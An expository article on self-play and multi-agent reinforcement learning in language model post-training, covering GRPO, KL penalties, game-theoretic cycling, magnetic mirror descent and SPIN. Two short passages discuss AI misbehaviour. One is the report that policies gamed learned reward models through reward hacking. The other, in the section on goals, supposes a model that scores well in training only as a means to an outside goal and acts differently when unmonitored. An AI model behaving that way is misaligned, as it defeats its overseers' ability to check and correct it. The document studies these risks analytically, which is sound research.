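# Self-play and multi-agent reinforcement learning in language model post-training

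## Post-training against an opponent that also learns

Self-play and multi-agent reinforcement learning train a language model through interaction with other players that can also change. These players may be earlier versions of the model, separate models, or the same model in a different role. Developers use both methods in post-training, the stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, a problem-solver or an agent. The older setup has one learner, a set of prompts and a fixed scoring method. Since 2024, researchers have increasingly added a second learner. The best way to play may then change whenever the other player changes, a problem long familiar in game theory.

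### How reinforcement learning changes a language model

Developers first pretrain a model by adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine how it turns input into output) to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across trillions of tokens of text. The pretrained model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a pretrained model that follows a question about the capital of France with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on example instructions and good answers.

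Reinforcement learning usually comes next. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two main kinds. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to fit a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer people would prefer. Developers then train the language model to score well on the reward model. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a direct check of the answer, such as whether the final number matches the known solution or the code passes its tests.

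The training loop is much the same in both. The language model is the policy, $\pi(y\mid x)$, which maps a prompt $x$ to probabilities over possible answers $y$. The training program draws a prompt, samples answers from the model and passes them to a grader, which is whatever assigns the reward. It then adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable, and samples again from the updated model.

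Much depends on the grader. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model, describes a grader with one rule for correctness and one for format. The model's developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen policies exploit them through reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

Developers also commonly limit how far the policy may drift. They keep a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and charge the policy for moving away from it. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The full objective is

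$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the price of drift. The divergence is the average, over answers the policy itself samples, of $\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. A policy therefore pays heavily for answers that the reference model would almost never have given.

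### Scoring answers against each other

A raw score says little unless one knows what score to expect on that prompt. An earlier algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates the expectation with another network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which takes the expectation from the model's other answers to the same question. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

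$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

and every token of that answer receives the same advantage. A positive value raises the answer's probability and a negative value lowers it. GRPO also takes from PPO a clipping rule, which limits how much a single batch can move the policy.

If the model answers a question four times and gets one right, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. With two right answers, the advantages would be 1 and −1, so the update reinforces a correct answer more strongly when it is the only one. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, the rewards are equal and give the update no direction. The model therefore learns nothing from problems that are far too easy or far too hard, which matters a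 great deal once a model is writing the problems.

In the original experiments, the developers sampled 64 answers to each of about 144,000 training questions and set the KL coefficient to 0.04. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%.

Practice on the KL penalty has since diverged. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics questions, was trained without the penalty or a reference model because two models would not fit in the memory of the two graphics processors used. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO without a KL term collapsed in tests where reward was rare and came only at the end of an attempt. However, the KL term in those tests measured distance from the policy that had generated the current samples, and the models were trained from scratch. The result therefore concerns the stability of updates and does not show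 that a pretrained model needs a penalty for moving away from its starting point.

### Why a fixed problem has a best policy

Reinforcement learning usually models a task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and the probability of each next state. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less.

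If all of these stay fixed, and there are finitely many states and actions and $\gamma$ is below 1, some policy is best. The reason is that one can settle the problem state by state. Let $V^*(s)$ stand for the most that any policy can expect to earn from state $s$. It satisfies

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

where $R$ is the reward and $T$ the probability of moving to $s'$. This equation has exactly one solution. A policy that takes a maximising action in every state is then optimal from every starting point at once, since how the agent reached a state has no bearing on what it should do there. Several policies may tie, but none does better.

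Ordinary post-training is a very small MDP. As Lambert points out, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is one action, and the answer does not determine the next prompt. With a KL penalty one can even write the optimum down:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The optimal policy is the reference model, reweighted towards reward. If the reference model gives a correct answer 10% of the time, correct answers earn 1 and others 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5, then the optimal policy answers correctly about 45% of the time. A smaller $\beta$ would bring it nearer to 100%. Without the penalty, every policy that puts all its probability on top-scoring answers is optimal, and there may be very many of those.

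All of this assumes that $r$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and the prompts stay fixed. Training then has an optimum to approach, though it may not reach it.

### What a second learner changes

Littman (1994), in *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, observed that an MDP can model other agents only as part of the environment, so their behaviour must be fixed. He instead used Markov games, in which each player's reward and the next state depend on all the players' actions.

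A very small game is enough to show the consequence. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, use the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a rabbit alone. With payoffs chosen for illustration, and the first player's payoff listed first:

| | Player 2 hunts stag | Player 2 hunts rabbit |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 2 |
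| **Player 1 hunts rabbit** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

Player 1's best action depends on what player 2 does, so the table alone doesn't determine it. Hunting the stag earns 4 if player 2 also hunts it and nothing if player 2 goes after rabbits, while hunting rabbits earns 2 either way. If player 2 hunts the stag with probability $p$, hunting it earns player 1 $4p$ on average, which is better than hunting rabbits when $p$ is above one half and worse when $p$ is below.

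Game theory replaces "the best policy" with two notions. A best response is the policy that earns the most against a given policy of the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing only its own. The Stag Hunt has three equilibria: both players hunt stag, both hunt rabbits, or each hunts stag half the time. Both players are worse off hunting rabbits than hunting stag. These multiple equilibria illustrate DiGiovanni and Zell's remark that "optimal" self-play does not appear to be well defined.

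How much of the old notion still applies depends on the kind of game. A two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, still has a target that can be specified without knowing the opponent, namely the policy with the highest guaranteed average reward. Suppose an attacker picks one of two tricks and a defender prepares for one of them. The defender wins a point from the attacker if the two choices match and loses a point otherwise. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because one side always has reason to switch. In equilibrium both choose at random with even odds, and a defender who does so averages zero whatever the attacker does. Another policy can earn more against a particular opponent. If the attacker uses the first trick 80% of the time, the even mix still averages zero, while always preparing for the first trick averages 0.6.

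In a strictly cooperative game, all players receive the same payoff. Some joint behaviour is then best for everyone, but there may be several such behaviours, and players who settle on different ones can fail together. In the remaining games, called mixed-motive or general-sum, the players' interests overlap in part. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives a version in which two prisoners who both stay silent (they "lie") serve two years each, and two who both confess serve seven each. If only one confesses, that one serves one year and the other serves eight. Confessing is the better choice whatever the other prisoner does, so the best action in a single round does not depend on the opponent. Yet the equilibrium, in which both confess, is worse for both than mutual silence. When the game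 is repeated, the best action depends on the opponent again. DiGiovanni and Zell note that against a player who always copies one's last move, cooperating earns the most over time.

An equilibrium is also weaker than an optimum. In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2003) objected to treating equilibrium as the natural goal of learning. They argued that it at best identifies conditions under which learning can stop, without specifying how to learn before then. It also doesn't determine which equilibrium to choose when there are several. They preferred to ask which learning strategy does best against a specified class of other agents, which restores optimality but makes it relative to that class. Some learners also never reach an equilibrium and cycle instead.

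### Four ways to supply the other player

The simplest approach is to freeze the opponent. The developer holds the other player's weights constant while the model trains, which makes the opponent part of the environment again, in Littman's sense. The task is once more an MDP and has an optimal policy, which is the best response to that opponent. However, a policy trained against one opponent may do badly against others.

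When the opponent is an earlier copy of the model, training becomes self-play in the usual sense, where a model learns by interacting with copies or past versions of itself. Zhang and colleagues describe a general scheme in which the developer keeps a population of policies, trains a policy against opponents sampled from it, adds the result to the population, and then revises how often each member is used as an opponent. The pool of opponents is fixed during each round, and a best response to it exists. The next round changes the pool, and usually the best response too, so training aims at a series of targets.

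Separate models may also learn at the same time, each with its own weights and reward. Each then has a nonstationary opponent, so an answer that wins early in training can lose later under the same rules. An attacker's success leads to updates in the defender, which change the reward for the attacker's next attempt.

Finally, one model with shared weights can play several roles, with only the prompt specifying which. This saves memory, but it fits the definitions above least well. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing strategy while the other's stays fixed, but an update to shared weights can change both players at once. In a zero-sum game, the two roles' rewards also always add up to zero, so every setting of the weights earns the same total reward, and maximising that total gives no reason to prefer one setting over another. The training signal exists only because the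 algorithm credits each role's answers with that role's own reward.

Other parts of the training set-up can change during a run besides the opponent. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative form of GRPO with no opponent, in which the developers keep retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers and reset the reference model to the current policy at each iteration. In other methods, the supply of problems changes. The objective can therefore change even when the opponent is frozen. Training against a changing opponent can also use a completely fixed grader, such as the rules of a board game.

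### The question about goals

Suppose a model gives correct and honest answers throughout training. It might have a stable tendency to answer truthfully. It might instead tend to give whatever answer the grader scores highly, if the grader rewarded the truth on every training prompt. Or it might have a goal that extends beyond training and seek good scores only as a means to it. The reward depends on the answers, so identical answers earn the same reward in all three cases. The differences appear later, on a prompt where the grader would have been wrong or when nobody is grading.

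One way to predict which internal goal a model will learn is to assume that training brings it close to the policy that earns most under the training objective, and then work out what sort of goal would generate that policy. Another is to consider the path that training takes. Lambert reports a relevant finding by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal that many different policies do well on a given task, and reinforcement learning on a model's own samples tends towards those closest to the model it started from. This finding is about behaviour and doesn't by itself show which goals a model learns, but it suggests that the optimum is not the only thing that determines where training ends up.

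When a model trains against a frozen opponent, there is a fixed optimum from which to reason about the model's behavior. When the opponent also learns, the best response keeps changing, and any equilibrium may be one of several that training may never reach. The question is whether this difference should change predictions about the goals and failures of models trained this way.

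## Why training against a learner can cycle instead of settling

Two learners may fail to reach a game's equilibrium even when there is only one, because each improvement by one player changes what would improve the other's play. Rock-paper-scissors is simple enough to show this by hand. A win earns 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, and in the only equilibrium both players choose each move a third of the time.

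### Rock-paper-scissors by hand

Suppose one policy plays both sides of rock-paper-scissors. It initially plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, written (0.5, 0.25, 0.25). Against this policy, rock wins as often as it loses, so its average payoff is 0. Paper beats rock half the time and loses to scissors a quarter of the time, so it averages +0.25. Scissors averages −0.25.

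The multiplicative-weights update, a standard learning rule, multiplies the probability $x_i$ of each move by an exponential of its payoff $u_i$, then rescales:

$$x_i'=\frac{x_i\,e^{\eta u_i}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_j x_j\,e^{\eta u_j}$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The formula is the KL-penalised optimum from the previous section, with the current policy in place of the reference model and $1/\eta$ in place of $\beta$. With $\eta=1$, the three numerators are 0.5, 0.321 and 0.195. Dividing each by their sum, 1.016, gives a new policy of about (0.492, 0.316, 0.192).

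The product of the three probabilities is largest at the equilibrium, where it equals 1/27 (about 0.0370), and it approaches zero as any move's probability does. The update lowers the product from 0.0313 to 0.0298, so the policy has moved away from the equilibrium.

Every later update does the same. The three payoffs always sum to zero, so the exponentials multiply to 1 and leave the product of the numerators unchanged. Rescaling then divides that product by $Z^3$. Since the policy's average payoff against itself is zero and the exponential is convex, $Z$ exceeds 1 everywhere except at the equilibrium.

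The table shows the policy over one cycle. The last column gives its exploitability, or how much a best-responding opponent could gain beyond the equilibrium payoff. That payoff is zero here, so exploitability is the largest of the three payoffs.

| Updates | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Product | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0313 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.0256 | 0.21 |
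| 7 | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.0154 | 0.28 |
| 12 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.0055 | 0.35 |

Paper overtakes rock, scissors overtakes paper, and rock returns with a larger share than it had at the start. Exploitability rises and falls during this cycle, reaching 0.65 after nine updates, so a single low reading would not show that training had settled.

Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. Halving the step size roughly halves the outward drift per lap, and the product stays constant and the policy returns to where it began only in the limit of infinitely small steps. Bailey and Piliouras (2018) proved in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* that multiplicative weights update moves away from equilibria in which every action has positive probability. Cheung showed in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* that in games with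 such an equilibrium, any constant step size sends play to the boundary, where some action's probability is zero.

### The average can be good when the final policy is not

The first twelve policies in the example, including the starting one, average about (0.27, 0.33, 0.40). An opponent who best-responds to that mixture gains only 0.07.

The usual explanation uses regret, the difference between what a player earned and what the best single fixed action would have earned over the same rounds. In a two-player zero-sum game, an action's payoff against the opponent's average policy equals its average payoff against the policies the opponent used. If both players' average regret shrinks to zero, neither could gain by switching to a fixed action against the other's average, so the two averages approach equilibrium. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues,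 2025) gives this as an identity in which the players' possible gains against the averages add up to the sum of their average regrets. A constant step size generally guarantees only an approximate equilibrium. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that when players learn from sampled play, the average approaches the approximate equilibria while the strategies themselves move to extremes.

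Researchers call the policy averaged over training the average iterate and the policy at the end the last iterate. *The Harder Path* (2026) makes a related distinction between algorithms whose played policies converge and algorithms that can output a good policy whatever they played during training. The difference between the average and last iterates matters for language models because developers normally release one set of final weights. They could reproduce the average iterate by storing many checkpoints and choosing one at random for each conversation. Averaging the weights would not reproduce it, because a network with averaged weights does not necessarily produce averaged probabilities. *From Poincaré Recurrence to Convergence in Imperfect Information Games* (Perolat, Munos and colleagues, 2020) gave the difficulty of averaging deep networks over time as a reason to want the policy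 itself to converge.

### Why shared weights do not help

Training can spiral even when a single model plays both roles and so might seem to have a single thing to maximise. The example above did so with one policy for both players. Hernandez, Denamganaï and colleagues (2020) call this arrangement naive self-play in *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework*. They combined several forms of self-play with PPO in a simple environment and report that policies changed cyclically during training.

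Since the two roles' rewards cancel, the policy changes only because the algorithm updates each role as though the other were fixed. These updates need not follow the gradient of a single objective. If they did, the effect of more rock on paper's payoff would equal the effect of more paper on rock's payoff, because both would be the same second derivative of that objective. In rock-paper-scissors, these effects are +1 and −1, so the combined update follows no such gradient and instead moves the policy around the equilibrium.

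When one language model plays both attacker and defender under separate prompts, the roles share weights, so an update for one can also change how the model plays the other. This might damp a cycle or strengthen it.

### How general the cycle is

*Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proved that cycling is typical of follow-the-regularized-leader, a broad family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights. Under these rules, each player adds up what every action would have earned so far and plays the mixture of actions that maximises this total minus a smoothing term.

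Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium giving every action positive probability, with players who learn in continuous time. From almost every starting point, play returns arbitrarily close to where it began, infinitely often. The proof relies on two facts. The dynamics preserve volume in the space of payoff differences, so a set of starting points with positive volume can never shrink to one point. A measure of distance from equilibrium also stays constant, which keeps the orbits bounded. For multiplicative weights in rock-paper-scissors, that measure depends only on the product of the probabilities used above. "Almost every" leaves out exceptional sets of starting points, including the set where both players have identical policies, so naive self-play needs the direct calculation.

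When no equilibrium uses every action, the players stop using the actions that appear in no equilibrium and keep shifting among the rest. They converge only if the game has a single equilibrium and no player randomises in it. A red-teaming game might meet this condition if one defence beats every attack, but it would not if each attack had its own counter.

The word "regularized" in the title can mislead readers who know the KL penalty. The smoothing term in these rules applies once, to the total over all rounds, while the KL penalty in post-training applies again in each round. That difference decides whether play settles.

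Other changes to the algorithm can also produce convergence. Optimistic multiplicative weights counts the most recent payoff twice, as a guess about the next one. Its last iterate does converge in two-player zero-sum games, but, as Cai and colleagues report from earlier work, it may do so arbitrarily slowly. Their own contribution is a way to turn an algorithm with a good average into one with a good last iterate:

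1. The original algorithm runs internally and proposes a policy in each round.
2. The player actually plays the average of all proposals so far.
3. The payoffs that come back are payoffs against the opponent's average. Because payoffs are linear, the player can multiply them by the number of rounds and subtract what it worked out earlier, which leaves the payoffs against the opponent's latest proposal.
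4. The player passes these recovered payoffs to the internal algorithm, which behaves exactly as it would have alone.

The internal proposals may cycle forever while the policies actually played converge. This requires both players to follow the procedure and keep a running average. If each player sees the payoff of every action, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to $1/T$ after $T$ rounds. If each sees only the payoff of the action it took, the rate is about $T^{-1/5}$, so cutting the error to a tenth takes roughly 100,000 times as many rounds. A follow-up, *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with $\tilde{O}\!\left(T^{-1/4}\right)$ Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026), reduces that factor to about 10,000.

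### What a penalty towards a fixed reference does

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied a rule much closer to ordinary post-training. Magnetic mirror descent maximises payoff minus two costs, one for moving away from the current policy and one for being far from a fixed reference policy $\rho$. The new policy is

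$$x_i'\;\propto\;\big(x_i\,\rho_i^{\alpha\eta}\,e^{\eta u_i}\big)^{1/(1+\alpha\eta)}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the pull towards the reference. Setting $\alpha$ to zero gives back multiplicative weights.

With the same starting policy, $\eta=1$, $\alpha=1$ and a uniform reference, the reference affects all three moves equally. The update therefore takes the square root of the earlier numerators and rescales them, which gives (0.412, 0.330, 0.257). The product of the probabilities rises from 0.0313 to 0.0351, then to 0.0368 after two more updates, so the policy is spiralling inward.

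The proof requires a step size no greater than $\alpha$ divided by the square of the largest payoff, which is 1 here. Under that condition, a measure of distance from the end point shrinks by a factor of at least $1+\eta\alpha$ at each update. The end point is a regularized equilibrium, in which each player best-responds to the other once the penalty counts as part of the payoff. In the example it satisfies

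$$x_i\;\propto\;\rho_i\,e^{u_i/\alpha}$$

with payoffs $u_i$ measured against $x$ itself. This again has the form of the single-learner optimum, except that the reward now depends on the policy being trained.

The uniform reference is a lucky choice, because it happens to coincide with the equilibrium of the game. A developer would more naturally use the starting policy. The results then depend on the size of the penalty:

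| Reference | $\alpha$ | Where training settles | Exploitability there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 1 | (0.46, 0.32, 0.22) | 0.24 |
| (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) | 0.1 | (0.34, 0.35, 0.31) | 0.03 |

With a strong pull towards the starting policy, training settles at a point almost as exploitable as the start. A weaker pull gives a less exploitable end point, but the guaranteed convergence is slower. With $\alpha=0.1$ and the largest step the theorem permits, the bound on the distance to the end point takes about 70 updates to halve, compared with one update when $\alpha=1$. Stability is therefore poor evidence of robustness, since a self-play run with a heavy KL penalty may level off only because the penalty holds it near the original model.

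Perolat and colleagues remove the bias by solving the penalised game, making its solution the new reference, and repeating. Each solution is at least as close to the true equilibrium as the last, and the sequence converges to it. In the example, one reset starting from the second row of the table lowers exploitability from 0.24 to 0.17. The argument assumes that each penalised game is solved before the reference changes, which a fixed schedule of resets does not ensure. Their method also puts the penalty in the reward. For magnetic mirror descent, which puts it in the update, *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that no convergence results are known when the reference changes or the penalty gradually weakens.

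The choice of reference also matters in learning from human preferences. Cai and colleagues note that this too can be modelled as a two-player zero-sum game, and that proofs of convergence for such preference games involve the same trade-off.

### Games that are not zero-sum

Most of these guarantees depend on one player's gain being the other's loss. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, explain why nothing comparable holds for games in general. They call learning uncoupled if each player's adjustment may depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoff function, but not on the other players' payoff functions. Training two separate models, each on its own reward, is uncoupled in this sense. The usual role-by-role update of a single model is too, although a developer who knows both rewards could in principle design a coupled update.

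By the theorem, no uncoupled rule guarantees convergence to a Nash equilibrium in every game, even if we consider only games with a single equilibrium. One example has three players with two actions each. Player 1 wants to differ from player 2, who wants to differ from player 3, who wants to differ from player 1. In the only equilibrium, each player chooses each action with probability 1/2.

Suppose an uncoupled rule did converge there and in all slightly altered versions of the game. A small change to player 3's payoffs moves player 1's equilibrium probability to, say, 0.51 and leaves the others at 0.5. Player 1 must stand still at that point in the altered game. Its own payoffs haven't changed and the rule is uncoupled, so it must also stand still at that point in the original game, where its equilibrium probability is 0.5. Player 1 therefore doesn't correct its own small errors while the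 others are at 0.5, and the same reasoning applies to players 2 and 3. As a result, deviations cannot shrink in every direction, and the equilibrium lacks the kind of stability the rule was supposed to ensure.

The proof assumes smooth, deterministic learning in continuous time that depends only on current strategies. It also concerns a guarantee across all games, so a particular pair of models may still settle. The result does not apply to two-player zero-sum games, or to potential games, in which one function describes every player's incentives, because in both a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. Uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, where players act on a coordinating signal and none gains by ignoring it.

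Even when training settles at an equilibrium, it may be a poor one. In the Stag Hunt of the previous section, a self-playing policy that starts by hunting the stag 40% of the time shifts towards rabbits and stays there, while one that starts at 60% shifts towards the stag. Neither run cycles, and both outcomes would pass a test for profitable deviations, although one has twice the payoff of the other. Adding a KL penalty doesn't reliably lead training to the better equilibrium. The convergence proof of Sokota and colleagues requires monotonicity, a condition that the unpenalised Stag Hunt doesn't meet, and a reference model that mostly hunts rabbits would pull training towards rabbits.

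DiGiovanni and Zell survey algorithms designed to reach efficient outcomes, where no alternative would be better for everyone. In one of them, the S-Algorithm, each player has an aspiration level that it gradually moves towards the rewards it receives. It repeats its last action if the reward met that level. If aspirations start high and fall slowly enough, the players provably find an efficient outcome in most repeated games without knowing each other's rewards. The outcome may still be unfair, and the time needed to find it grows exponentially with the number of players.

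### Which assumptions fail for large networks

Large language models violate most of the conditions behind these theorems:

| The theory assumes | In language-model training |
|---|---|
| The learner can adjust each action's probability separately | All answers depend on the same weights, so reinforcing one answer changes others |
| Payoffs are linear in what the learner adjusts | Payoffs are linear in the probabilities but not in the weights |
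| The learner sees the payoff of every action | The grader scores only the answers that the model happened to produce |
| Steps are infinitely small or follow a set schedule | Updates have finite size and come from noisy batches |
| The payoffs themselves never change | Developers may retrain the reward model or change the supply of problems |
| Learning continues indefinitely | A run ends after a limited number of updates, perhaps before a cycle could complete |

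These failures weaken the predictions of cycling as well as the guarantees of convergence. A network may generalise from one attack to a whole class of them, and so not have to learn to resist each one separately. It may also do worse than the theory suggests.

One concern is that sampling can miss rare answers. In the worked example, paper recovers from 3% because every update uses its payoff. But if training has pushed an answer's probability down to one in a million, only about one in 16,000 groups of 64 samples will contain it, so the model may get no signal when the answer becomes useful again. Another concern is the number of possible answers. The sampled-payoff bound of Cai and colleagues grows with the fifth root of the number of actions. If every possible 1,000-token answer from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens counts as an action, there are $10^{5000}$ actions, and the bound is too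 large to guarantee anything for any feasible run.

Most of the experimental evidence on neural networks comes from small games. Sokota and colleagues used magnetic mirror descent to train deep networks on small versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, board games with hidden moves, and reduced an approximate measure of exploitability. This suggests that regularization can still help when the formal assumptions don't hold, though these games are far smaller than a conversation.

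The measure had to be approximate because exact exploitability requires a true best response, which nobody can compute for a language model. Developers can instead freeze the model and train a new opponent against it. The opponent's gain is a lower bound on exploitability, since a stronger opponent might gain more. A theorem that a defender is safe at equilibrium, such as the one proposed for red-teaming, therefore doesn't by itself show that the final checkpoint of a training run is safe.

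## Self-play fine-tuning and games over human preferences

Some self-play methods have a fixed target even though the opponent keeps changing. In self-play fine-tuning, the target is a set of example answers, and each version of the model learns to distinguish those examples from the previous version's answers. In a preference game, two policies compete to give the answer a judge prefers, and the judge's preferences determine the equilibrium.

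### How SPIN works

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced the method known as SPIN. It starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning and uses the same kind of data, prompts $x$ with example answers $y$. Each iteration has four steps:

1. The current model, with weights $\theta_t$, writes its own answer $y'$ to each prompt.
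2. The training program pairs the two answers and labels the example the winner and the model's answer the loser.
3. A new copy of the model trains to make winners more probable relative to losers, with the old model frozen as the point of comparison.
4. The new model becomes the opponent, and the process repeats.

Nobody checks whether the example is really the better answer. The loss is

$$L=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+e^{-g}\right)\right],\qquad g=\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}$$

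Each term of $g$ acts as an implicit reward, which is positive when the new model assigns an answer a higher probability than the old model did. Before any update the two models are identical, so $g$ is 0 and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If $\lambda=1$ and the new model doubles the probability of the winner and halves that of the loser, the loss falls to 0.22.

Chen and colleagues derive this formula from a game. One player scores answers and tries to rate the examples above the opponent's answers. The other writes answers to earn high scores, with a KL penalty for moving away from its previous policy. If the score is $f$, the writer's best policy is proportional to $p_{\theta_t}e^{f/\lambda}$, the same form as in ordinary post-training. Solving for $f$ gives $\lambda\log(p_\theta/p_{\theta_t})$, up to a constant. Training a network to score answers therefore also produces the next writer,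 so one network can play both parts.

SPIN's loss closely resembles that of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. SPIN needs only example answers, so no one has to compare pairs as in DPO, and it replaces both the rejected answers and the frozen model at every iteration.

### Where SPIN stops

If the model's distribution of answers already matches the distribution behind the examples, $p_{\text{data}}$, no other weights give a lower loss. If the distributions differ, some value of $\lambda$ leaves room for improvement. When training solves each iteration exactly, and the network can represent the solution, the next model is

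$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and the examples use answer A 80% of the time while the model uses it 20% of the time. With $\lambda=2$, the model's probability for A rises from 20% to 50%, then 67%, then 74%, approaching 80%. Each update halves the gap in log-odds between the model and the examples.

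In general the fraction is $1/\lambda$, so with $\lambda=1$ one exact update would reach the target. When $\lambda$ is below one half, each update overshoots the target by more than the error before it, and the sequence diverges. A larger $\lambda$ prevents this divergence, whereas in rock-paper-scissors smaller steps only slow the spiral.

Supervised fine-tuning loss is also lowest when the model's distribution equals that of the data. Any advantage of SPIN must therefore come from how training approaches this optimum with limited data and updates.

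In the original experiments, Chen and colleagues ran SPIN on Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on about 200,000 dialogues from the UltraChat collection, using 50,000 of the same prompts. Over four iterations, the model's average score on six benchmarks rose from 58.14 to 63.16, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose by more than 10 points. Further supervised fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than one point to the average. After two iterations, SPIN also outperformed a version of the model trained by DPO on about 62,000 comparisons judged by GPT-4. Training longer in the first iteration helped less than generating new losing answers and training for a second iteration.

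These results are for a small model on benchmarks of that period. The UltraChat dialogues came from OpenAI's models, so the experiments show a model learning to imitate another model, although Chen and colleagues describe the target as human data. The gains shrank towards zero with each iteration, and they acknowledge that a fixed target distribution caps performance.

### SPIN as adversarial imitation

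Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, place SPIN in an older family of methods, many of them from robotics. In adversarial imitation learning, one player learns a reward that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the other learns to earn that reward. With $\pi^*$ for the source of the examples, the objective is

$$\max_r\,\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sigma\big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[r(x,y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]\big)-\psi(r)\Big]$$

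where $\sigma$ is an increasing function and $\psi$ restricts or penalises the reward. The choice of these two functions determines which distance between the model and the examples the game minimises:

| Variant | $\sigma(t)$ | Best reward for an answer | Distance minimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SPIN | $t$ | $+R_{\max}$ if the examples make it more probable than the model does, $-R_{\max}$ if less | Total variation |
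| Standard SPIN | $-\log(1+e^{-t})$ | $\log(\pi^*/\pi)$ | KL divergence |
| SPIF | $t$ | $\dfrac{1}{c}\cdot\dfrac{\pi^*-\pi}{\pi^*+\pi}$ | Mixed chi-squared |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. Li and colleagues propose a new variant, SPIF, which penalises the square of the reward and so keeps the optimal reward between $-1/c$ and $1/c$. Standard SPIN minimises the same divergence as supervised fine-tuning, which again suggests that the two methods aim for the same solution but train towards it differently.

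Neither version of SPIN caps its rewards. If an answer has a probability of 0.1 in the example data and one in a million under the model, the optimal SPIN reward is about 11.5. It rises to about 25 if the model's probability is one in a trillion. With $c=2$, the SPIF reward is about 0.5 in both cases. Large rewards do the most harm when the example is no better than the model's own answer. The SPIN loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' rewards widens, so training can keep separating equally good answers and fit noise in the data. Li and colleagues found that the size of SPIN's gradients began near $10^4$ and fell to around $10^{-4}$, while SPIF's typically stayed between 10 and 100.

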